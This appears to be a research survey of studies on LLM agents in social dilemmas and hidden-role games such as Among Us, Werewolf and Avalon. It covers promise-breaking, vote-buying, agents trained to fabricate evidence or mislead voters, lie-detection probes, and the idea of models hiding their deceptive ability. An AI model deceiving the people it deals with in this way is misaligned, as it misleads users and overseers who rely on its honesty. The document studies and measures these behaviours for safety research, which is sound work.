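Each turn, an agent can tell its neighbours whom it will attack next, or that it will not attack anyone. The researchers varied whether agents had explicit permission to lie in these declarations, and whether they had a reputation memory showing how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions.

| | Biosphere left at the end | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|
| **No permission, no memory** | 40% | 26% |
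| **Memory only** | 54% | 32% |
| **Permission only** | 46% | 40% |
| **Permission and memory** | 61% | 47% |

Permission to lie and reputation memory were each associated with better survival and a healthier biosphere, and runs with both had the best results. But permission to lie was also associated with more fighting, about 345 attacks per run compared with 312 to 321 without it. Reputation memory made little difference to the number of attacks.

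The amount of biosphere left is a better guide to how the whole society did than the survival rate. In an earlier set of runs in which agents could not see their neighbours' resources, the biosphere ran out in 39 of 48 runs, yet 55% of agents counted as survivors on average. An agent therefore seems to count as a survivor if other agents had not eliminated it before the run ended, even if the run ended in collapse.

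Without explicit permission to lie, 44% of declarations did not match what the agent did next, compared with 65% with permission. Reputation memory barely changed these rates, though it was associated with better outcomes for the society. Perhaps the agents used it to decide whom to believe but didn't try to earn a good record themselves.

Not every mismatch was a lie. Agents made a declaration in one turn and acted in the next, after seeing how their neighbours' forces had changed, so an agent that sincerely planned an attack and then changed its mind counted as a liar. The 44% figure may therefore overstate how often agents lied. The increase when lying was allowed is better evidence of deliberate deception, since agents could change their minds in either condition.

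Much of this increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations, and even less often when they had reputation memory. Bhandary and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to betray others directly. But these are percentages of all declarations, most of which may have been threats. If, for example, agents promised peace in only 4% of declarations and then attacked in 2%, they would have broken half their promises.

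The declarations may have helped despite being so unreliable. When the researchers removed them, the biosphere ran out in 40% of runs instead of 7%. According to the abstract, telling agents how much biosphere remained reduced its depletion, but the detailed results show the opposite for runs that began with a large biosphere. In those runs, agents that knew the true level left 57% of the biosphere at the end, compared with 73% for agents that did not.

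### Reputations that outlast a game

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studies agents that keep memories across many separate games. The agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, play The Resistance: Avalon, in which good players try to complete missions and a secret minority of evil players tries to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. After each game, the program reveals the roles, and the agents write notes on one another to read in later games. The program then assigns new roles at random.

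The same five agents played 50 games in a row. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked them by how often the others had described them positively. In the remaining 30 games, the top two joined missions 150 times, compared with 103 times for the bottom two. Reputation therefore seemed to influence whom the agents trusted, although the comparison involves only four players.

In the donor game, a player's record is useful because the player will probably behave the same way again. In Avalon, a good reputation was not a good reason to trust a player, because the program may make a loyal player a traitor in the next game. The agents' notes about each other largely reflected these assigned roles. Other agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after he had played a good role and never after he had played an evil one, and they already knew his role when they wrote this. Some agents recognised the problem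 and warned the others not to rely on old impressions.

Memory might still have helped the good players. In games with five to ten players, evil teams won 40 of 60 games when the agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they did not. But a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and it didn't appear in the eight-player games, where evil teams won all ten games with memory.

Ellawela also found that evil players with higher reasoning effort more often let early missions succeed, apparently to build trust before a later sabotage. They did so in 9 of 12 games with medium or high effort and in 27 of 76 games with low effort. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy waited in a similar way, but researchers had tuned it to win. The evil players in Avalon were instructed to deceive and to appear trustworthy, so their behaviour shows that they can deceive in this way but not whether they would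 without such instructions.

### Promises over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues examined whether agents become more honest as they get to know each other. Groups of five played six games, most of them social dilemmas, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the group what it would do, and then chose its actual move. The agents then saw all the announcements and moves, rated how much they trusted each of the others, and read these ratings before the next round.

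In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points of value and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 points to its share of the bill, so it gains 3.8 points whatever the others do. But if all five order the expensive dish, each earns 2 points instead of the 3 they would earn if all ordered the cheap one.

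Groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 97% of their announcements in this game, promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98%, but its agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned nearly 3 points each. Their false statements do not fit the definition of deception because the agents did not gain at anyone's expense. Counting only broken announcements would make the two models look equally untrustworthy.

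In both cases, the agents had nearly always described the mismatch in their private plans. Shi and colleagues call such mismatches premeditated, but note that a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its decision. The researchers' instructions may also have encouraged such plans, because they asked separately what the agent planned to do and what it would say.

The same model could be honest in one game and dishonest in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on whichever member worked least, but it broke 62% of its announcements in a game where somebody had to volunteer for the good of the group. In the first game, agents gain by matching one another's effort, so they have little reason to mislead anyone. In the second, each agent would prefer someone else to volunteer.

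In another game, each agent received five tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the program multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each agent would earn 5 points if nobody contributed and 7.5 if everyone contributed all five tokens.

| | Broken announcements, first → last round | Average points, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
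| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 89% → 90% | 5.99 → 5.21 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude both became honest, but only Claude became more cooperative. GPT-5.2 ended up contributing almost nothing and reporting this truthfully. Vallinder and Hughes found a similar difference between older models from the same two companies, though in a different game.

Shi and colleagues did not run these games without the trust ratings, so they can't tell whether the ratings made the agents more honest. Repeating a game did not always make agents more honest. In the game that needed a volunteer, GPT-5.2 acted against 10% of its announcements in the first round and about a third in the last.

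Memory also did little to help a trusting agent in a group with other models. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced its choice first, it earned 0.02 points per round, while they earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. The gap remained for all ten rounds, although the Llama agent could see what had happened and rate the others accordingly. But when two Llama agents dined with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more.

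### Which rules went with honesty

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) varied the rules of a similar shared-pool game. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds. The agents could read the history of the game but had no separate reputation scores.

Agents contributed more often when they could communicate, especially in public. They contributed something 59% of the time when they couldn't communicate, 70% when they could send only private messages, and 92% when they could send public ones. Even when all messages were public, Alibaba's Qwen Plus broke a third of its promises. In versions of the game with an elected manager, some agents privately offered favours in exchange for votes, to win or keep the role. The agents fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

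Some models also broke more promises when the manager's punishments were less visible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none when punishments were public, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% respectively when punishments were anonymous, meaning nobody could see who had imposed them. DeepSeek V3 broke none under any of these rules, while Qwen broke about 21% under both public and anonymous punishment.

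These small differences are weak evidence. Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each version and did not report how much the results varied. Two of their experiments included the same condition, with no manager and no communication, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. In the first of these experiments, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed almost equal amounts, even though GPT-4o had been the least successful model in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. Differences between models may depend heavily on the game.

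The studies agree most clearly that permission to lie increased deception. It led to more false claims in the bidding game and more mismatched declarations in the sustainability game, although agents often misled others without permission. Lying was also common where the listener could never discover the truth, as in the bidding game. In the shared-pool game that Shi and colleagues used, two of the three models stopped making most of their false announcements once everyone could see the outcomes.

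The evidence on reputation memory is mixed. The sustainability game is the only study that switched it on and off while measuring dishonesty, and it found almost no change in the overall rate. This is consistent with the theory of the donor game, which requires agents to lose something when others learn of their conduct. A record of broken promises won't deter an agent if its neighbours don't act on the record, or if the agent gains more from misleading them than it loses.

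Researchers may also have encouraged dishonesty through the goals they set. Ying and colleagues told agents to persuade the client to choose them. Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their own payoffs, as did Seyedin and colleagues. None of these studies included a version without such a goal, so they can't show how much of the lying came from the models' habits and how much from their instructions.

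## Games of hidden roles: Werewolf and Among Us

Unlike the agents in a social dilemma, the players in a game of hidden roles can't all do well by being honest. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers, most of whom know only their own role. Each night, the werewolves kill a villager. Each day, the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf before the werewolves take over the village.

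Among Us is a video game with a similar structure. Most players are crewmates on a spaceship who have tasks to complete, and one or more are impostors who try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the players hold a meeting and vote. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that Among Us has an advantage over Mafia, where nobody can disprove a player's claims, because players can base their arguments on where they saw each other.

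### Why one side has to lie

These games are zero-sum between the two sides. A werewolf that admits its role helps the villagers win.

Repeating the game doesn't give werewolves a reason to be honest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a liar risks losing the gains from future cooperation. A werewolf has no such gains to lose, because no agreement between villagers and werewolves could raise both sides' chances of winning. A long memory also doesn't help much if players get new roles every game, as in the repeated games of Avalon that Ellawela studied.

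Honesty is useful within a side, but the villagers don't know who is on theirs. A hidden-role game can reward agents for working with allies and catching liars, but it also rewards those in the hidden role for deceiving everyone else. Liars win about half the time in a well-balanced game of Werewolf, whereas the worlds that ozb and others propose are meant to make them lose over time.

### Three outcomes from the same game

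Researchers trained agents on such games before language models could play them well. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game in which four crewmates collect fuel while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The agents could communicate only through public votes, which they could change until voting closed.

The researchers trained the same kind of agent ten times from different random starts. In three runs, the crewmates came to win mainly by voting out the impostor, and in two by delivering the fuel. In the other five, the impostor won by freezing the crewmates. Some crewmates learned to move in pairs and vote together, and some impostors learned to attack only crewmates who were alone.

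Kopparapu and colleagues think the runs settled into different patterns because the winning side soon won so efficiently that the other side had little chance to learn a response. These agents also had the extra training task of predicting each player's role. Without it, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs. A designer who ran a simulated society only once could easily mistake one of several possible outcomes for the only one the rules can produce.

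### Rewarding crewmates for listening and speaking

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a simple text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. A reward for winning reveals little about which messages helped, since a crewmate can argue well and still lose. They therefore added two more signals:

- **Listening:** Between messages, the program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. Training raised the probability that it gave to the true impostor.
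- **Speaking:** After each message, the program added up the probabilities that all living crewmates gave to the true impostor. The speaker's reward was the change in this total.

Suppose three crewmates suspect the true impostor with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which total 0.9. One of them says it saw the impostor leave the room where the body was, and the probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which total 1.8. The speaker's reward is the increase, 0.9. The researchers trained impostors with the sign of this reward reversed, so impostors earned more when the crewmates became less sure of the truth.

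With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against impostors trained specifically to beat them.

In early experiments, the crewmates learned to win without discussion. They all stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke, which was the impostor. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's training fixed, so the others couldn't rely on it to follow a private convention.

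The speaking reward depends on what the listeners believe, whether or not the speaker's evidence is real. In the example, the speaker would earn the same 0.9 if it had invented the sighting. The trained crewmates had no need to hide their role, but they still learned to lie, often making up evidence to get the right player ejected. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game and want future training to reward truthfulness.

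### Rewards for reading others and for influencing them

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tried a similar approach in more games and with newer models, most with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They first rewarded a model only for winning, but the results were unstable. In Werewolf, the trained player's side won 88% of the time at its peak during training but only 38% at the end.

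The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. The Assassin can win at the end of the game by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side with secret knowledge. When trained only on wins and losses, the Assassin improved steadily. It learned to say little and agree with the others during the game, and to concentrate on the final guess. Winning was a useful training signal for this role because it depended largely on one skill.

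The researchers then rewarded particular skills directly. A reward for identifying hidden teams in Avalon raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, from about 55% to 78%. To train influence, they used the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. All five models improved. DeepSeek-7B improved the most, becoming much better at getting innocent players voted out, while Qwen3-4B barely improved.

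Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for both reading and influencing others. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They also won 72% to 96% of games against nine other models playing the werewolves.

The evidence from human ratings is weaker. The paper reports that blinded human raters preferred the trained players' games, but one of its checks refers to a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the opponents. This suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

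The combined reward has no term for truthfulness. It also penalizes agents for illegally revealing secret team knowledge in public, which is reasonable in a game but punishes some true statements. Zhang and colleagues call influence a dual-use ability, since an agent that can help a team coordinate could also manipulate people. They warn that rewarding persuasion alone may produce effective but misaligned agents.

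### Finding liars improved more widely than hiding

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a reward for winning. They first trained their main model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate moves from games that stronger models had won. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games, playing each deal of roles eight times so the algorithm could compare results from the same starting point. The imitation step may explain why this training went better than Zhang and colleagues', but neither team tested that.

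The model's win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, rose from 33% to 81% on the three training games and from 39% to 54% on three games it had not trained on. The gain on the new games was fragile, since in a second run with the same method the win rate on them reached 51% and then fell to 38%.

He and colleagues also reported results by side. Gemma was the opponent throughout training, while Qwen3.8-27B was new to the trained model:

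| Wins across all six games | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the hidden player, against Gemma** | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| **Finding the hidden player, against Qwen3.8** | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| **Playing the hidden side, against Gemma** | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| **Playing the hidden side, against Qwen3.8** | 27% | 38% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players whichever opponent it faced. It also made the model much better at hiding from Gemma, but no better at hiding from Qwen3.8. The model may have learned weaknesses specific to Gemma, much as Piche and colleagues' agent learned that GPT-OSS-120B would accept a false claim about scissors. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train agents to catch liars without making them better at lying. But they come from one model, and training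 against many opponents might well teach a more general ability to hide.

### Rating deceivers and detectors

Other researchers use these games to study models without training them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 games of *Among Us*, each with five crewmates and two impostors. The instructions explained the rules and goals but did not suggest ways to deceive.

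Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have. Its Deception Elo depended on its results as an impostor and its Detection Elo on its results as a crewmate. All ratings started at 1500. An impostor rated R, facing crewmates with an average rating of C, has this expected chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

An impostor's rating rises by 32 × (1 − E) after a win and falls by 32 × E after a loss, where E is its expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1700 against crewmates averaging 1500 has a 76% expected chance of winning, so it gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

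Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better than the others as impostors but only about as good as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection. Those models date from early 2025, though, and He and colleagues' results suggest training can improve detection substantially.

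Deception Elo is also an imperfect measure of deception, because an impostor can win without telling a convincing lie if it plans its movements well and kills out of sight. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another experiment with the game, found that deception did not by itself decide who won, and that most of the deception was equivocation rather than outright lying.

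### Looking for lies inside the model

Hidden-role games are useful for building lie detectors because the program records what happened. If an impostor claims to have been in the engine room, researchers can check where it was.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used such records to test probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that take as input the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. Their probes used 5,120 numbers from a middle layer of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. They trained separate probes on several datasets, one of which paired answers to factual questions with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

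AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on contrasting examples from earlier research, with no data from the game, had an AUROC of 0.94 for detecting lying in Among Us and 0.99 for detecting deception. Probes trained on the game also worked on other datasets.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with true and false answers and no instruction to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suspect the probes failed there because the model was not trying to deceive anyone. When they gave Phi-4 the start of a false answer about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it continued truthfully, saying that your eyes would get tired and sore. If they are right, the probes respond to something about the intention or instruction to deceive, and a false statement alone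 does not trigger them.

The deception label closely matched the impostor role, and each impostor's instructions stated its role, so the probes may have scored highly for deception by detecting text about being an impostor rather than deception itself. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this risk. They also found that the probes sometimes reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

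To separate lying from playing the impostor, researchers need honest statements by impostors and lies by crewmates. Impostors in these games did make honest statements, but crewmates almost never lied. The crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues could supply such lies, since they invented evidence against the real impostor. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) includes deception games played with the same Among Us software in a much larger training set for lie detectors. The set's labels record whether each example contains a knowing falsehood.

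Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. With these features, they could detect deception but not prevent it. One feature related to honesty distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But when they adjusted the strongest features to make impostors more honest, small adjustments had no effect and large ones produced nonsense. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which tested models in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, goes further and calls current safety tools "blind" in its title.

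### Studying liars and training them

Researchers can study lies in these games without making any model more deceptive. *QUACK* (2026) audits false claims in a similar game, but warns that a measure of how easily others catch lies could help someone make lies harder to catch.

Training carries a more direct risk. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso considered it fairly low, because a model trained to deceive in their game would be no better at useful work and would stay in the sandbox. That is reasonable for a research model not meant for use elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues, and He and colleagues, see such games as a way to develop social skills for practical assistants, which would be used outside the sandbox.

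A developer could reduce the risk by training a model only as a villager or crewmate and using a separate model for the hidden side. Sarkar and colleagues' experiment shows that this is not enough if the reward depends only on persuasion. The developer would also need to penalise false statements, which is feasible in Among Us because the game tracks every player's location.

### What a permitted lie shows

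People don't usually consider a poker player dishonest for bluffing, since everyone has agreed to a game that includes it. Similarly, an impostor's lie is deception but not a betrayal, because the other players know that someone among them has to lie.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it is hard to know what such a lie shows about a model. The paper distinguishes deception that works like a reflex from deception chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs. For example, a dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

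Researchers could run a similar test in Among Us by changing what the other players know. If an impostor gives a false alibi only when no other player saw where it was, it is probably choosing its lies based on what others believe. That would show that the model can deceive strategically, but not that it wishes to deceive anyone outside the game. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive or is just following instructions in a fictional setting.

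Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest with its users, and that an honest model would lie in 95% of its games as an impostor and a dishonest one in 99%. If the researcher sees the model lie in one such game, the probability that it is dishonest rises only from 50% to 51%. A lie permitted by a game's rules is good evidence that a model can deceive, but very weak evidence about its honesty elsewhere.

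Refusing to lie would be more informative in this example, but it could also mean that the model plays badly. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso mention another possibility, that future models might hide their ability to deceive so that researchers can't study it.

Lies that the rules do not permit are better evidence about a model's honesty than lies they allow. In *The Secret Agenda*, the model plays a secret fascist leader, and the other players ask about its loyalties. A law in the game forbids lying, but nobody enforces it and the next president can pardon offenders. If the model lies, it shows that it will break a stated rule to win, although it is still playing an assigned villain. A researcher could go further by pausing the game and asking the impostor, from outside the game, which role it has. An impostor that lies to the other players but tells the researcher the truth is treating the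 permission to lie as limited to the game.

This reasoning applies to models that researchers only observe. Training a model on hidden-role games could change how it behaves elsewhere, and *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that dishonesty can spread from narrow training. Developers who train on these games would therefore need to test the model's honesty outside them. One suitable test is AI-LieDar, which He and colleagues used. It is a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news.

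## Tests of whether learned cooperation carries over to other games

Researchers who train agents in a simulated society hope for transfer, meaning that behaviour learned there will appear in settings the agents never trained on. A few research teams have measured transfer by training a language model on one game and testing it on others, which range from near-copies of the training game to games that have little in common with it.

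### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They compared ordinary payoffs with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalises the agent whenever it defects against a partner that has just cooperated.

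These rewards favour different behaviour. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the players' total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A utilitarian agent should therefore cooperate with everyone, including a partner that always defects. A deontological agent may retaliate, because its rule only forbids defecting against a partner that has cooperated. Neither reward favours defecting against a cooperative partner, even when doing so would earn the agent more points in the game.

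The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, using prompts that differed from the training prompt only in the payoffs. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but so did the selfish behaviour of models trained on ordinary payoffs. The transfer failed when the researchers reversed the labels of the two moves or the order in which the prompt listed the payoffs.

If the prompt always lists the cooperative move first, a model can do well in training either by working out how each move affects its partner or by learning to pick the first move. Either way, it will look cooperative in a new game with the same layout. Reversing the order distinguishes the two, because only a model that has learned the layout will keep picking the first move and so defect. The breakdown suggests that the trained models relied at least partly on the layout.

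An and Du (2026) criticise the experiment on similar grounds in *MoralReason*. They argue that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to show that the model learned anything general. They also object that the method rewarded only the model's choices, which reveals little about how it reached them.

Their own experiment rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for both its reasoning and its answer on two-option moral dilemmas. On dilemmas it had not seen, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarian ethics and 0.450 for deontological ethics. But those dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same format, so the criticism partly applies to this experiment too.

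The gains may also be smaller than they look. The score compares how well the model's choices fit three moral theories, and one setting in the formula controls how much the differences are magnified. If the choices fit the theories 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, the first theory could score 0.35 or 0.92 depending on that setting. At the setting that gives 0.35, no score could rise by more than about 0.42, so the reported gain of 0.757 must be partly due to magnification.

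Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on synthetic examples from economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. One version was meant to maximise its own payoff, while the other was also meant to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas and on a game in which two firms repeatedly set prices.

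The pricing game shows that transfer isn't always desirable. Two firms that cooperate by keeping prices high both earn more, but at their customers' expense. A model that has learned to cooperate with the other player could become good at colluding, because the customers are not players in the game.

### One trained agent in a team of five

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng et al., 2026) examined whether one trained agent could make untrained agents more cooperative. It used the Red-Black Game, an iterated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team's members take turns arguing for a move, then decide by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game multiplies these payoffs by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in the last round, when betrayal is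 most tempting.

The trained agent, which the researchers call a seed, was a copy of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. It learned by imitating about 300,000 example messages, not by playing for rewards. Kimi K2, a larger model, wrote the messages for 10,000 simulated games. The researchers instructed Kimi K2 to recommend cooperation in every message, even after the other team had exploited the speaker's team, and to persuade teammates by appealing to everyone's welfare. They filtered out examples that argued for retaliation.

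The trained seed agent played three versions of the game that were not in its training data but had the same rules. One was about a trade war, one was about sharing computer chips, and one had no story. Teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a seed agent raised this to 62.2%, and teams of five seed agents cooperated in 95.6% of rounds.

Two further tests show how much of the single-seed effect came from the cooperative arguments:

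| Fifth member of the team | Rounds in which the team cooperated |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen agent | 24.8% |
| Seed that could only announce its vote | 38% |
| Qwen agent trained on general reasoning problems | 41% |
| Seed that could argue freely | 62.2% |

Adding the agent trained on general reasoning also seemed to help, even though it had learned nothing specific to cooperation. This may be partly chance, since teams made up entirely of such agents cooperated only 31% of the time. The seed's effect also varied by story. In a further set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip-sharing story but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war.

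The baseline was low because the researchers deliberately chose Qwen3-14B, the model with the worst average score of the seven they compared. Untrained teams of Llama 3.1, a smaller Meta model, cooperated in 62% to 70% of rounds. A single Qwen seed raised this to about 92%, so the effect was not limited to Qwen teammates.

### Cooperating with a team that always defects

According to the study's appendix, the opposing team defected in every round of the main experiments. If the seed's team also defects in an ordinary round, each team loses 3 points. If it cooperates, it loses 6 points and the opposing team gains 6. Cooperating therefore raises the combined score from −6 to 0, but only the opposing team benefits.

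The seed therefore succeeded by persuading its teammates to keep cooperating with a team that never cooperated back. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards had the same weakness. *Moral Alignment*'s deontological agent would at least be free to retaliate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the weakness is general, and that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

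It isn't entirely clear which opponents the teams faced in each experiment. With three or four seeds that could only announce their votes, teams cooperated half the time, and the two teams' combined score averaged 0. That result would be impossible against a team that always defected, because every round in which both teams defect lowers the combined score by at least 6.

### From team debates to trading sugar

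Hsing and colleagues also tested their trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world that looks quite different. A hundred agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice, and they need both to survive. Half use up sugar faster and half use up spice faster, so they can help one another by trading. Two agents talk to negotiate a trade, and each then decides whether to hand over what it promised, so either can cheat.

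The main comparison was between a population of 100 copies of the trained model and a population of 100 untrained agents. Both populations received the same instructions to put self-interest first and exploit others. Among the trained agents, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% among the untrained ones. Old age, rather than starvation, caused 85% of deaths among the trained agents and 13% among the untrained ones.

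These figures compare a fully trained population with a fully untrained one, so they don't show what a single seed can do. But they show that the training affected behaviour in a setting with private conversations, varying amounts of goods and no team votes. Each trade still contains something like a prisoner's dilemma, as Hsing and colleagues acknowledge, but the test game differed from the training game much more than in Tennant and colleagues' experiment. The effect was also strong enough to override the instruction to exploit others. That would be welcome if someone were trying to misuse an agent, but it also means that the trained agents disobeyed an instruction.

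Trade success is only a rough guide to honesty, because an encounter can fail either when the agents never reach a deal or when one of them breaks its promise. If completed trades are those that both sides honoured, the trained agents cheated in at most 8.5% of encounters. The untrained agents might have cheated often, or they might have kept every promise but rarely reached a deal.

The researchers also mixed trained agents into a population of untrained ones, this time giving the trained agents altruistic instructions and the untrained agents neutral ones. A trained and an untrained agent traded in 76% to 83% of their encounters. Two untrained agents traded in only 30% to 38% of theirs, whether half the population was trained or none of it was. The trained agents thus cooperated with unfamiliar partners, but trading among the untrained agents improved markedly only late in the run, and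 only when half the population was trained.

Hsing and colleagues say it is unclear whether the seed's arguments would still work against agents that deceive strategically. The seed was trained on appeals to shared welfare, which a dishonest teammate could easily imitate.

### Which games to train on

*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to settings further from the training game. It describes a language model trained with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language. In interactive environments on unrelated subjects, the model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions.

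Learned cooperation carried over to other games only if the model had trained on iterated public goods games, in which several players contribute to a shared pool. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer, possibly because a model can do well with one partner by copying that partner's last move, but in a group there is no single move to copy. The difficulty of the training game also had to suit the model's ability.

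One researcher's account of unfinished, unpublished work points the same way. In *beyond single agent safety training llm agents to cooperate*, Yves asked for funding to continue training models with moral rewards on social dilemmas, with the aim of getting them to manage a shared resource in larger groups. Yves reported that transfer "hasn't worked yet" with training on single-round, two-player games, but expects longer games and a better mix of opponents to help.

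Practice on one set of games can also make agents worse at another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games. This practice reduced the agents' payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game where players could punish one another. By contrast, letting agents send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if they all cooperate but anyone who cooperates without enough help does badly.

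### Unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates in a new game may still fail with new partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest that tested this. Concordia is an open-source program that simulates social situations in ordinary language. Its "game master" describes the scene and decides what happens when agents act.

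The contest used five kinds of situation: coordinating a visit to a pub, haggling, organising workers, forming a state and taking part in a reality show. Entrants could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on new ones with unfamiliar partners. Some partners were naively altruistic, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only under certain conditions. The top five agents then played one another to decide the winner.

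Each agent played in two modes. In the first, copies of the agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few outsiders joined. In the second, the agent was in the minority and had to work out the group's customs. With only the first mode, an agent could score well even if it cooperated only with its own copies.

Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled in complex situations that required persuading others or enforcing norms. Agents that enforce norms poorly are a serious problem for a society meant to reward honesty, since the threat of sanctions deterred betrayal among DeepMind's Diplomacy agents.

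The contest tested the design of agents more than their training. Entrants could change only the code around the language model, such as the agent's memory and how it processed observations. The organisers also chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its own goal only by finding ways for others to gain too. These scenarios measure the ability to cooperate well, but they can't distinguish a calculating agent from a trustworthy one.

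Spending time in a cooperative group does not necessarily change how an agent treats others afterwards. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), language models played ten rounds in groups, some with "anchoring agents" that set an example of cooperation. The models then made one decision in a new setting. Those from the cooperative groups were not significantly more generous than the rest, and the choice of model predicted generosity better than anything that had happened in the group. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, only when everyone's choices had been public and a fifth of its group had been anchoring agents. The models had read about the earlier rounds but had not been trained on them, so training could still have a lasting effect.

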